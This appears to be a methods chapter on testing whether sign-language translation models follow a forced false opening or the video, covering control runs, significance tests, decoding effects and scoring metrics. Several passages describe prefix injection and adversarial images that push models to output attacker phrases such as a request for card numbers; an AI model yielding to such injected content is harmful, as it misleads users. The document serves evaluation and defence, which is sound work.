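Each control is a further run of the same model, with one thing changed.

| Run | Prefix | Visual input | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test run | False | True video | What the model writes after a false opening |
| Clean run | None | True video | Which errors it makes anyway |
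| True-prefix run | True | True video | Which changes come from forcing an opening |
| No-video run | False | None | What the preceding words produce alone |
| Mismatched-video run | False | Another item's video | Whether the output follows the video it receives |

Content override means that the injected output makes a false claim that the uninjected output did not, so a clean run is essential. If a translator says the rain will ease during the day even without the prefix "am tag", the prefix did not cause the mistake. The clean run also identifies videos that the model can't translate at all. These should stay in the results as a separate group, since leaving them out for one model but not for another would make the comparison unfair.

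The no-video and mismatched-video runs show how much the video still contributes after the prefix. If the test run mentions rain, snow and the Alps while the no-video run produces a generic forecast of sun and cloud, the video supplied most of the content, even if the model continued with the false time of day. If the two outputs are identical, the video didn't affect the wording, though it may have changed the token probabilities.

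Hamidullah and colleagues use both controls in their measure of visual grounding. They switch off cross-attention for the no-video run and swap videos within a batch for the mismatched one. Both runs use the same preceding words as the run with the true video. The researchers then compare a token's probability given the true video with the *larger* of its probabilities in the two control runs. Suppose (with invented numbers) that "nachmittagsstunden" has a probability of 0.50 with the true video, 0.60 with no video and 0.20 with another video. Comparing 0.50 with the control average of 0.40 would suggest that the true video supports the word, but comparing it with 0.60 shows that the word is more probable without any video.

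This procedure scores one fixed text under three conditions. A thorough test also includes a separate experiment in which the model writes freely under each condition. Hamidullah and colleagues do not show what either translator writes after an injected prefix when the video is missing or mismatched.

Each of these controls has a weakness. Switching off a decoder's cross-attention puts it in a state that didn't occur in training, which may itself make the output strange. A mismatched video avoids this problem, but PHOENIX-2014T is so repetitive that a randomly chosen replacement may also describe rain at night. The replacement then supports the same words as the true video and makes the model look less grounded than it is. It is better to choose a replacement whose reference differs on the fact under test, for example one that describes a dry afternoon, and to use the same replacement for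 every model.

A graded version weakens the video instead of removing it. When Hamidullah and colleagues increased the share of dropped frames from 1 to 40 per cent on PHOENIX-2014T, the BLEU score fell from 23.6 to 16.8. They did not combine this with injected prefixes. If prefixes override the video when their influence on the output is stronger than that of the visual evidence, a false prefix should do so more often as more frames are dropped.

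The full design is practical to run. It combines six prefix conditions (five prefixes and no prefix) with three video inputs (the true video, a mismatched video and no video), which makes 18 runs per item. Running both greedy decoding and beam search doubles that to 36, or 3,600 short outputs per model for 100 videos.

### Comparing models on the same videos

Every model should receive the same videos with the same prefixes. Some forecasts are easier than others, and some give much clearer evidence about the time of day. These differences then affect all the models, and the tester can compare the models' results video by video.

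Suppose two translators, A and B, each receive the prefix "am tag" with the same 40 night-time forecasts. A scorer decides whether each output shows content override. The counts below are invented.

| | Override in B | No override in B |
|---|---|---|
| Override in A | 12 | 8 |
| No override in A | 2 | 18 |

Model A fails on 20 of the 40 videos and model B on 14, a difference of 15 percentage points. The 30 videos on which they agree don't help decide which model is more resistant. Only the other ten do, called discordant pairs because exactly one model fails on each. If the models were equally resistant, the failure in each discordant pair would be as likely to be A's as B's.

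An exact McNemar test calculates how surprising the observed split would be in that case. Let $b$ and $c$ be the numbers of discordant pairs in the two directions and $n=b+c$. For an unequal split, the two-sided p-value is

$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

For the 8 to 2 split, this gives $2\times(1+10+45)/1024=0.109$. Equally resistant models would produce a split at least this uneven about 11 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a difference. A 9 to 1 split would give 0.021.

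When all n discordant pairs point the same way, the formula reduces to $2\times(1/2)^n$. Six such pairs give a p-value of 0.031 and five give 0.063, so a comparison with fewer than six discordant pairs cannot reach significance at the usual threshold of 0.05. Videos on which the models agree add no discordant pairs, so the number of videos must be considerably larger. If the models disagree on a quarter of the videos and four in five of the disagreements go against the same model, about 80 videos give roughly an 80 per cent chance of a significant result.

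The same reasoning applies to GPT-5.5 in the image experiment by Chen and colleagues, where successes fell from 9 to 6 on the same 100 tasks when the image gave the exact response. We don't know how many tasks changed outcome, but the p-value is at least 0.25, the value if only three tasks changed, all in the same direction. The fall is therefore not good evidence that the exact response worked less well on GPT-5.5.

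McNemar's test can also compare conditions within one model, such as a false prefix and a true one on each video, but it assumes that the pairs are independent. Greedy and beam outputs for the same video are often almost identical, so counting them as two pairs exaggerates the evidence. Counting several prefixes on one video as separate pairs has the same effect. Testers should either analyse each combination of prefix and decoding method separately or combine each video's results into one outcome.

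Analysing each combination of prefix and decoding method separately makes a false positive more likely. Five prefixes and two decoding methods give ten comparisons. If the models did not differ and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05. The tester should choose the main comparison before seeing any outputs, and report the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

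### Faults that invalidate a test

If the models receive different videos, a difference in their results may come from the videos. The printed examples from Hamidullah and colleagues have this problem. For "am tag", they show the gloss-free SpaMo on three videos and the gloss-based TwoStream-SLT on three others. Across all the examples, the two models have only three videos in common, all with "ab den" under beam search. Three pairs can't give a p-value below 0.25.

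The same researchers call their examples representative but do not explain how they selected them. Examples can show that a behaviour occurs, but to measure a failure rate, testers need to choose the sample before anyone has seen the outputs, either at random or by taking every item that meets a stated condition. They should report the total number of items along with the number of failures.

Counting prefixes that are compatible with the input as false prefixes inflates the apparent failure rate. For example, one of the videos on which SpaMo received "am tag" ("during the day") has a reference about Thursday's weather. The phrase is compatible with that reference, so continuing it is not in itself an error.

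The models being compared may use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Hamidullah and colleagues note that gloss-based systems work mostly with whole words and gloss-free systems with pieces of words. The same German phrase may therefore be two tokens in one model and four in another. Both models should receive the same text, even if the number of tokens differs.

The end of the prefix needs particular care. A model that writes pieces of words may treat the last word as unfinished and extend it, turning "nachmittag" (afternoon) into "nachmittagsstunden" (afternoon hours), whereas a model with whole-word tokens cannot. Testers can prevent this by marking the end of the word in the tokeniser's own way. A stray space at the end can also change how the text splits, and Anthropic rejected prefilled answers that ended in a space. The token healing option in Transformers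 should be off, because it replaces the last tokens of a prompt with suitable extensions and so can alter the prefix under test.

In a model such as mBART, the German prefix must come after the language token. If the test software puts it straight after the start token, it removes the language signal, and the model might then fail for a reason unrelated to the false claim. Decoding the whole output into text, including the special tokens, shows whether the prefix is in the right place.

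Each model may come with its own default decoding settings for beam width, output length and repetition, which can change how it continues the prefix. Testers should therefore set these values explicitly and publish them. Using the same values for every model is not always fair, because a length penalty has a different effect when one model uses more tokens for the same sentence. If the best settings differ, testers can run both models with shared settings and then with each model's recommended ones.

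## Running greedy and beam decoding on the same prefix

Greedy decoding and beam search can produce different sentences from the same injected prefix. The model's probabilities are identical in both runs, but the two methods examine different continuations.

### Forcing a prefix and encouraging one

Let $a$ be a forced prefix, $c$ and $c'$ two continuations of it, and $x$ the video. Beam search compares outputs by their log probability. Both outputs start with $a$, so the term $\log p(a\mid x)$ cancels:

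$$\log p(a,c\mid x)-\log p(a,c'\mid x)=\log p(c\mid x,a)-\log p(c'\mid x,a)$$

This is why beam search cannot drop an injected prefix at any beam width. The prefix still influences the later words because both terms on the right-hand side are conditioned on $a$.

An instruction in the prompt only makes the prefix more likely, as does the text that Chen and colleagues printed on images, so beam search can still drop the prefix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an instruction raises the probability of "am tag" (during the day) to 0.5, while "in der nacht" (in the night) stays at 0.3. The best continuation has a probability of 0.2 after "am tag" and 0.5 after "in der nacht". If each phrase is treated as one step, greedy decoding commits to "am tag". A beam of two keeps both openings, finds totals of 0.10 and 0.15, and returns the sentence about the night.

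An instruction that encourages the prefix strongly enough has the same result as forcing it. If the instruction raises the probability of "am tag" to 0.9, the best sentence with that opening has a probability of 0.18, and no sentence with another opening can reach that because the other openings share only 0.1. Testers should report whether they forced the prefix or only encouraged it, since a beam search that avoids an encouraged prefix may be unable to avoid a forced one.

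### Two continuations of one forced prefix

After a forced prefix, greedy decoding and beam search can still disagree about the rest of the sentence. Suppose the model has two main ways to continue:

| Continuation | First token | Rest of the sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Greedy decoding takes A because 0.6 is more than 0.4. A beam of two keeps both first tokens and returns B because B's total is twice A's.

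Whether beam search helps depends on which continuation the video supports. Suppose the video forecasts rain easing at night, and the forced prefix is "am tag" (during the day). In the favourable case, A is "scheint die sonne" (the sun shines) and B is "und in der nacht lässt der regen nach" (and at night the rain eases). Greedy decoding then adds sunshine that isn't in the forecast, while beam search correctly says that the rain eases at night. The forced prefix remains, but the continuation is about as faithful to the video as the prefix allows.

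If "und" instead has a probability of 0.6 and "scheint" 0.4, greedy decoding goes back to describing the night, and beam search outputs the sunshine. This could easily happen with a stock phrase, because "die sonne" is almost certain after "scheint", whereas there may be several ways to say that the rain eases at night.

If "und" leads to three such wordings with a probability of 0.3 each, the model gives the true message a total probability of 0.54 and the false one 0.36. Beam search still returns the false one, because it compares individual sentences and no single true wording exceeds 0.18. PHOENIX-2014T is full of stock phrases, so this harm is plausible there, though nobody appears to have measured how often it occurs.

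### Beam width, search errors and model errors

If the visually supported continuation starts with the sixth most probable token after a forced prefix, a beam of four drops it immediately, while a beam of eight keeps it for at least that step. A wider beam generally finds more probable sentences, although it can occasionally find a less probable one.

*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of text translation, distinguishes search errors from model errors. A search error occurs when the decoder does not find the highest-scoring translation, and a model error occurs when the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. In the favourable case above, greedy decoding makes a search error. In the swapped case, the model makes a model error by giving "scheint die sonne" the highest score, and greedy decoding avoids that sentence only because its search fails to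 find it.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, counted search errors exactly. Each added token lowers an output's log probability, so once their search has one complete translation, it can discard any partial translation with a lower score. They applied this method to 2,169 English sentences that a model translated into German.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
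|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiments, the model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Greedy decoding and beam search produced reasonable translations because they failed to find the empty ones. Even with a beam size of 100, beam search missed the most probable translation for 53.6 per cent of the sentences. With their largest model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8 per cent of sentences.

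A forced prefix rules out an empty output, so the closest equivalent is one that ends right after the prefix or a very short continuation. A wide beam might therefore return "am tag" and little else. Such an output contains few false statements, so a scorer could mistake it for resistance to the prefix.

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, asked why beam search works better than exact search. They looked at surprisal, the negative log probability of each token:

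$$u_t=-\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Exact search minimises the sum of the token surprisals, so it may accept one very surprising token if the later ones are unsurprising enough to make up for it. Ending a translation at the first word is an extreme example. Beam search with a small width tends to remove such candidates early, which leaves text with more evenly spread surprisal. Meister and colleagues argue that people prefer such text.

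In the English-to-French experiment, BLEU was 36.42 with a beam of 5, 32.83 with a beam of 100 and 14.66 with a beam of 500. With an added penalty for uneven or high surprisal, BLEU stayed close to 36 even with a beam of 500.

This suggests a disadvantage after a false prefix, because returning to what the video shows may require one surprising word, such as "und" after "am tag", before the sentence becomes predictable again. In the favourable case, B's surprisals are 1.32 and 0.15 bits, against 0.74 and 1.74 for A. A beam of two is wide enough to keep B there, but if several other tokens were more probable than "und", a narrow beam would remove B before its advantage appeared. Neither study tested this. Both used text alone and relied mainly on BLEU, which does not separate unsupported content from other errors.

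### Length normalisation and early stopping

Plain log probability favors short outputs because every token lowers the total. Many decoders correct for this by dividing the score by the output's length. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this correction on about half of their sentences. It raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 but lowered the score of beam search with a beam size of 10 from 37.0 to 36.3.

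Length normalisation can also undo the cancellation of the forced prefix. Suppose "am tag" is two tokens long and has a log probability of −6.9, or about one in a thousand. One continuation has four tokens and a log probability of −1.2. Another has eight tokens and a log probability of −3.2. The result depends on what the software counts:

| Score | Short continuation | Long continuation | Winner |
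|---|---|---|---|
| Total, no normalisation | −1.2 | −3.2 | Short |
| Average over the continuation | −0.30 | −0.40 | Short |
| Average including the prefix | −1.35 | −1.01 | Long |

In the last row, the prefix adds the same −6.9 to both totals, but the longer output spreads it over more tokens. A less probable prefix therefore gives long continuations a greater advantage. These have more room both to return to the video and to add unsupported details. Software that counts the prefix's tokens but not their log probability favors short continuations instead. Testers can avoid both effects by leaving the prefix out of both the score and the length. A fixed bonus per token, another common correction, avoids this problem because the prefix adds the same bonus to every candidate.

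The stopping rule matters too. Stahlberg and Byrne's beam search stops when the best candidate is complete. This is safe without normalisation, because the other candidates' scores can only fall, but with normalisation an unfinished candidate can still overtake. Suppose a complete continuation averages −0.30 per token and an unfinished one averages −0.40 over four tokens. If the unfinished one continues with four tokens at −0.10 each, its average rises to −0.25 and it wins if the decoder has not already stopped. Meister and colleagues ran their search to a fixed maximum length unless every candidate had ended, which avoids this problem as long as the maximum is high enough.

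### Recent measurements with images

Several studies from 2026 compare greedy decoding and beam search in models that describe images, but none of them injects a prefix. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, report the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object missing from the picture, so lower is better. Both studies use 500 photographs from the COCO dataset, and the second also uses AMBER, which has 1,004 annotated images.

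| Source | Model | Images | Beam width | Greedy | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lai | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | COCO | 5 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | COCO | 3 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | COCO | 3 | 47.8 | 48.2 |
| | Shikra (7B) | COCO | 3 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| | Qwen2-VL (7B) | COCO | 3 | 31.4 | 30.8 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | AMBER | 3 | 32.0 | 35.5 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | AMBER | 3 | 31.7 | 38.8 |
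| | Shikra (7B) | AMBER | 3 | 47.0 | 44.1 |

Hallucination rates were higher with beam search than with greedy decoding in six of the eight comparisons, so beam search did not reliably reduce hallucination. Most of the differences are small, and only the 7.1-point rise for the larger LLaVA model on AMBER is clearly more than chance if the greedy and beam outputs are treated as independent samples. A paired analysis of the same images might detect others. The two COCO results for LLaVA-1.5 (7B) used different beam widths, but they may also have used different samples of photographs, so they do not show that a beam of five is worse than a beam of three.

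Two other comparisons found almost no effect. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL (3B) hallucinated in 34 per cent of its answers on the MM-HallBench test with either method. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), greedy decoding and a beam of two gave identical total scores on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions about pictures. Beam search has almost nothing to search when the answer is one word, so tests of this kind provide little evidence of how a model continues a sentence.

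A small beam width can improve general caption quality. In *Interactions between visual encoder architectures and attention mechanisms in image captioning*, Bartosiewicz and Iwanowski (2026) tested widths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 on captioning models of an older design. Widths of 2 and 3 consistently beat greedy decoding, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. However, they scored captions by their similarity to human-written ones, so a caption can score well while mentioning something that is not in the image.

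To find the best-supported sentence, the decoder needs a score that measures support. *HaloProbe* (2026) ranks beam candidates with a separate hallucination detector. *Attention to details, logits to truth* (2026) adds a bonus to candidates whose latest token gave more attention to the image. The bonus is the same for every possible next token of a candidate, so it can change which candidates survive but has no effect on greedy decoding. Attention is also a doubtful guide to support, since Wang, Yang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 gave similar amounts of attention to real and hallucinated objects.

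None of the studies cited here compares decoders at scale on injected prefixes. Hamidullah and colleagues used both greedy and beam decoding for their printed examples but do not give the beam width or length settings. Results for ordinary captions are a weak substitute, because without an injected prefix, beam search can abandon a bad opening.

### A procedure for comparing decoders

To explain why greedy and beam decoding produce different numbers of false outputs, the tester needs both the counts and the probability the model assigns to a continuation that the video supports.

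1. Fix the prefix as a sequence of tokens, and keep the video, maximum length, length normalisation and stopping rule the same in every run. Leave the prefix out of all scores.
2. Before decoding, write several continuations that fit the prefix and that the video supports. For "am tag" and the night-time forecast, one would be "und in der nacht lässt der regen nach".
3. Feed each of these to the model as if it had already written it, and add up the log probabilities of its tokens, including the token that ends the sentence. If the decoder normalises by length, do the same here.
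4. Decode at widths 1, 4 and 8, and record the winning continuation and its score each time.
5. Note the step at which the best supported continuation drops out of each beam.

The table uses invented scores to show how to read the results. Each score is a log probability, so a number closer to zero means a more probable continuation.

| Video | Width 1 | Width 4 | Width 8 | Best supported continuation | Interpretation |
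|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False, −3.8 | Supported, −3.0 | Supported, −3.0 | −3.0 | Search error in greedy decoding |
| 2 | False, −4.1 | False, −3.6 | False, −3.6 | −2.9 | Search error at all three widths |
| 3 | False, −3.0 | False, −2.6 | False, −2.6 | −5.2 | Model preference for the false continuation |
| 4 | Supported, −3.9 | False, −3.1 | False, −3.1 | −3.9 | The same preference, hidden by greedy decoding |

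Videos 2 and 3 call for different fixes, though they look the same from the outputs alone. For video 2, the model already gives a supported sentence a higher probability than the false one, so a better search could find the supported sentence. For video 3, a better search would not help, and the tester would have to change the model or the score.

A supported continuation that scores higher than the winner proves a search error. Failing to find one doesn't rule out a search error, because the model may give a higher probability to a supported wording that the tester did not think of. Writing more paraphrases reduces this risk. Adding up their probabilities also shows whether the model divides a large share of the probability among many true wordings, as in the "und" example.

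Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search could find the highest-scoring continuation of the forced prefix. It would discard every partial output that scores below the best complete one found so far. This may be practical for short weather forecasts, but the search can be slow. In their tests with length constraints, Stahlberg and Byrne gave up on a sentence if it took more than a day on one processor. Without a length constraint, the highest-scoring output might be the prefix followed immediately by the end of the sentence.

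## Scoring the outputs: did the model follow the prefix or the visual evidence?

Hamidullah and colleagues labelled each output in their injection test as "fooled" or not, based on whether the model followed the prefix instead of the visual evidence. This label merges prefix integration (whether the output continues the prefix grammatically) with content override (whether the prefix makes the content false). A model can continue an injected opening in perfect German and still report the forecast correctly, or write broken German and get the forecast wrong.

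### Two labels instead of one

The table gives an example of each combination.

| | No content override | Content override |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix integrated | "ab den nachtstunden lassen regen und schnee an den alpen nach" (from the night hours, rain and snow ease in the Alps) | "ab den nachmittagsstunden lässt der regen oder schnee an den alpen nach" (rain or snow eases in the Alps from the afternoon on) |
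| Prefix not integrated | "am tag tiefer luftdruck bestimmt unser wetter" (roughly "during the day low pressure determines our weather") | "ab den regen und schneefälle lassen die alpen im laufe des tages nach" (roughly "from the rain and snowfalls the Alps ease in the course of the day") |

In the top row, the first example is invented and the second comes from SpaMo. Both examples in the bottom row come from TwoStream-SLT. Three of the four translate the Alpine forecast, in which rain and snow ease at night. The exception is "am tag tiefer luftdruck bestimmt unser wetter", whose reference says that low pressure will determine the weather over the next few days.

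In that output, the model put the subject, not the verb, directly after "am tag". Without its first two words, the output is a correct sentence that agrees with the reference, except that it omits the next few days. The output about the Alps in the bottom row is ungrammatical from the start, since "ab den" requires "schneefällen". It also moves the easing from night to day.

Both override labels are provisional because the study printed no clean runs.

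Two annotators could apply the following rule:

1. Read the first clause. If the injected words fit into it grammatically, mark the prefix as integrated. Ignore mistakes in later clauses.
2. If the prefix is integrated, keep it. If not, delete it. List what the remaining text claims about times, places, events and amounts.
3. Compare each claim with the video, or with the reference if nobody available knows the sign language. Mark it as supported, contradicted, absent or unclear.
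4. Cross out any contradicted or absent claim that the clean run also makes. If at least one remains, mark the output as content override.

Step 2 deals with false prefixes. In "am tag lässt der regen nach" ("during the day the rain eases"), the false time is part of the model's claim. In the output about low pressure, "am tag" isn't connected to the rest of the text, so the annotator judges only what follows it. Omissions need a separate count because leaving out a fact differs from stating a false one.

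The annotators should work independently, without knowing which model wrote each output. Their raw agreement can be misleading if overrides are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator finds an override in 10 per cent of outputs and they agree on 88 per cent, $p_e$ is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$, so kappa is only 0.33.

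### Changed answers and delivered targets

Attacks on images have the same scoring problem. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) slightly altered the pixels of seven images to make models produce a chosen phrase, such as "visit www.example.com". They used seven target phrases and four small open models. In each of 6,615 pairs, they compared a model's answers to the same question about the original and the altered image. They scored separately how much the answer had changed and whether it contained the attacker's target.

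| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Answer changed, according to a string comparison | 66.4% |
| Answer changed substantially or completely, according to a language model | 46.6% |
| Answer contained anything related to the target | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| Answer contained the target or something of the same kind | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| Answer contained the target word for word, or nearly | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

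Counting every changed answer as a success would give a rate 88 times as high as counting only answers with any target-related content, if changes were identified by string comparison. Under the language model's stricter definition of a change, it would be 62 times as high. BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the pairs, and none of its answers changed. Excluding BLIP-2, more than 99 per cent of answers changed according to the string comparison, and 1.1 per cent contained target-related content.

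A string comparison with the clean run would be even less useful for injected prefixes, because the forced opening changes nearly every output, including the correct ones.

The intermediate category is open to dispute. For the target "tell me your card number", one model described an altered shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. Liu and Lao count this as partial success, but a model that misreads a bill might mention account numbers even if nothing pushed it toward card numbers. One could check this by counting how often images made for the other six targets produce the same words.

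The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned the categories. Liu and Lao compared its labels with those of a second labeller and found a kappa of 0.77 for target content and 0.64 for the amount of change. They call the second labeller human in places, but it was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The kappas are therefore evidence that two language models largely agree with each other, not that either agrees with people. When a language model judges a prefix test, people should also label at least a sample of the same outputs.

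### CHAIR and the injected words

Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers mostly rely on automatic scores. CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, originally measured the share of objects in a caption that were missing from the picture. Hamidullah and colleagues adapted it to translation by counting content words instead of objects and using the reference translation instead of the picture:

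$$\text{CHAIR}=\frac{\text{unsupported content words in the output}}{\text{all content words in the output}}$$

A word is unsupported if it appears more times in the output than in the reference. For German, their program keeps nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers, except those on a list of very common words. It reduces the remaining words to their base forms, so that "lässt" matches "lassen".

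Testers should remove the injected words before calculating CHAIR. If a model writes 10 content words and 3 are unsupported, its CHAIR is 0.30. An unsupported word in the prefix would raise the score to 4/11, or 0.36, although the model has made no further mistake. A supported word would lower it to 3/11, or 0.27. Leaving the prefixes in would also distort a comparison between "Am tag", which contains one content word, and "ab den", which contains none.

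Even when the prefix is left out of the count, CHAIR can miss a content override. After "ab den nachmittagsstunden lässt der regen oder schnee an den alpen nach", SpaMo then predicts some rain in the east and north and partly clear skies. Excluding very common words, a hand count gives 11 content words after the prefix. Four are unsupported: "nachmittagsstunden" (afternoon hours), "osten" (east), "teilweise" (partly) and the second "regen" (rain). The second "regen" is a reasonable translation, but the reference uses "schauer" (showers) there.

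Replacing "nachmittagsstunden" with "nachtstunden" (night hours) makes the time right, but the true forecast gets the same CHAIR score as the false one, 4/11. This is because the reference contains "nacht", and the program treats "nachtstunden" as a different word.

CHAIR also doesn't measure how the words relate to one another. If the reference forecast is rain in the north and sun in the south, an output that swaps the two can score a perfect zero. An output that breaks off after a few words can also score well.

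Subtracting each video's clean-run CHAIR score from its injected-run score removes some of the penalty for paraphrase, since the model's usual wording affects both scores. Some of the penalty remains because a forced opening often makes the model rephrase the rest of the sentence.

### The case against BLEU

BLEU penalises rephrasing more heavily than CHAIR because it compares sequences of words. In *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase the outputs of four translation models on PHOENIX-2014T. SpaMo's BLEU score fell from 22.2 to 9.3 and TwoStream-SLT's from 28.2 to 12.7. Their scores on BLEURT, a metric trained to compare meanings, rose slightly.

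BLEU could bias a prefix test in favour of TwoStream-SLT, even when both models' outputs are equally accurate. When SpaMo integrates "am tag", it moves the verb and loses some word sequences that match the reference. TwoStream-SLT often leaves its sentence as it was, so it keeps those sequences.

In *Beyond BLEU* (2026), Ranum, Fish and colleagues make the more basic objection that a model can score well on BLEU without understanding much of the signing. They tested five gloss-free models and SingleStream, a simpler version of TwoStream-SLT that also learns from glosses. When they masked the signers' hands in PHOENIX-2014T, three of the gloss-free models kept 80 to 83 per cent of their BLEU scores.

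That result alone doesn't prove that the models were guessing, since signers also convey meaning with the face and mouth. But the gloss-free models still scored 7.3 points on average with both the hands and the face masked. That is more than the differences researchers use to rank the six models, since the best and worst are only 2.5 points apart on the original videos. The models probably weren't only guessing, though. No model scored above 1.2 when the researchers replaced the visual input with noise, so the masked videos may still have provided some information, such as arm movements.

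When noise replaces the video, much of what the models still get right is function words, such as articles and prepositions. Ranum and colleagues attribute 37 per cent of the BLEU scores to these words, many of which have no equivalent in the glosses. On PHOENIX-2014T, the models produced 69 per cent as many correct function words with noise as with video, whereas for content words the figure was between 7 and 16 per cent across the two datasets.

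Test sentences that repeat training sentences also inflate BLEU. In PHOENIX-2014T, 31 test references appear word for word in the training data, and the models averaged 52.5 BLEU on these and 21.4 on the rest. A prefix test should analyse these sentences separately, because a model that has memorised a sentence may respond differently to a false opening.

### Asking questions about the output

As an alternative to BLEU, Ranum and colleagues have a language model write multiple-choice questions from the reference, then answer them using only the translation. The translation's score is the percentage of correct answers. One option is always "not stated", so the model doesn't have to guess. The researchers discard questions that the model can answer without any text and questions with more than one correct answer.

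On PHOENIX-2014T, the gloss-free models scored between 52.6 and 56.2 per cent, and SingleStream scored 65.5 per cent. But SingleStream's BLEU score was 23.5, almost the same as the best gloss-free model's 23.6.

The evidence that this method agrees with human judgement comes from text translation and paraphrasing, not sign language. The method is also less sensitive to a single false fact than one might expect. In a test with pairs of similarly worded English sentences, paraphrases scored 95.4 per cent, but pairs with different meanings still scored 55.7 per cent because most of the questions were about details the two sentences shared.

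An injected prefix causes the same difficulty. A PHOENIX-2014T reference yields about nine questions, so a forecast that is wrong only about the time of day would lose roughly 11 percentage points. For a prefix such as "am tag", it would be better to ask directly when the rain and snow ease, with options such as "at night", "in the morning", "in the afternoon" and "not stated". Including "not stated" distinguishes an omission from a false claim, which neither BLEU nor CHAIR can do.

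A language model can also rate the whole translation. In *Lost in Translation, Found in Context* (2025), five people scored 70 sign language translations, and a language model's ratings correlated with their scores more closely than the other automatic metrics did. Yazdani and colleagues suspect that such ratings are too lenient toward fluent text with small hallucinations, though they had no human judgements to test this.

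One of their examples supports the suspicion. For a reference sentence about the weather gradually calming down over the weekend, SpaMo predicted widespread calm and fairly dry winter weather, which a language model rated 65 out of 100. The rating rose to 85 after a paraphrase that barely changed the content. A content override often produces a fluent sentence with one false fact, so an overall rating is likely to underestimate the override.

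### The reliability measure, step by step

All of these scores compare texts. Hamidullah and colleagues' reliability measure instead estimates how much each token depends on the video, and it needs no reference translation once its weights have been trained.

The calculation starts with the three passes described earlier: true video, no video and another item's video. The token examined is always the one the model ranks highest with the true video.

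Next, the measure compares the decoder's internal state with and without the video. This hidden state is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as an arrow with a direction. If $u$ is the state with the video and $v$ the state without it, the measure takes the angle $\theta$ between them as a fraction of a half turn:

$$s_t^{\text{hid}}=\frac{\theta}{\pi},\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

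A value of 0 means that removing the video didn't change the direction, 0.5 means that it turned the direction by 90 degrees, and 1 means that it reversed the direction. A high value shows that the video affected the decoder, but not that the video supported the chosen word.

A second internal signal is the attention difference, which is the average attention on the video positions minus the same average when the video is masked, rescaled within each sentence. This signal may contain little information in models where every encoder position belongs to the video, because the attention weights on the video then add up to one for every token. SpaMo's language model also receives a text prompt, so the share of attention on the video can vary.

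The remaining signals compare probabilities. As explained earlier, the comparison uses the larger of the token's probabilities in the no-video and mismatched-video passes:

$$p_{\text{cf}}(y_t)=\max\{p_0(y_t),\,p_{\text{mis}}(y_t)\}$$

The log-probability margin is then

$$s_t^{\log}=\log p_{\text{vid}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{cf}}(y_t)$$

The measure also includes a logit margin, which uses log odds instead of log probabilities, and a version of the log margin mapped to the range from 0 to 1. Finally, it subtracts each control probability from the probability with the true video. The table gives an example for two tokens with invented probabilities.

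| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the true video | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability with no video | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Probability with another video | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Log-probability margin | 0.18 | 3.0 |
| Logit margin | 0.41 | 3.88 |
| Margin squeezed to 0–1 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Gain over no video | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Gain over another video | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The model assigns both tokens the same probability, so that probability alone would not distinguish them. Removing the video barely lowers the probability of token A but greatly lowers that of token B.

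The margin can also be negative, which would be informative after a false prefix. In the earlier invented example, "afternoon" had a probability of 71 per cent with the video and would have had 95 per cent without it. Its margin is therefore −0.29 or lower, which shows that the video was still lowering the probability of the word the model chose.

The measure combines the signals into one reliability score per token:

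$$z_t=b+\sum_i w_i\,s_{t,i},\qquad r_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here the $s_{t,i}$ are the two internal signals and the probability signals for token $t$, each with its own weight $w_i$. The second formula converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the weights and the constant $b$ to predict CHAIR. In the version trained to detect hallucinations, the log-probability margin had by far the largest weight. The hidden-state angle had a small negative weight, so a larger angle slightly lowered the score.

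Testers can also add the token's plain probability with the true video to the score. This makes the score a better predictor of CHAIR, but the probability measures the model's confidence, so testers who want to measure visual grounding should leave it out.

The last step turns the token scores into a sentence score. The researchers mainly use the average of the lowest tenth of the token scores. If 18 tokens have reliability scores of 0.8 and 2 have scores of 0.1, the average of all 20 is 0.73, but the average of the lowest tenth is 0.10. Averaging only the lowest tenth makes one or two ungrounded words visible in an otherwise grounded sentence.

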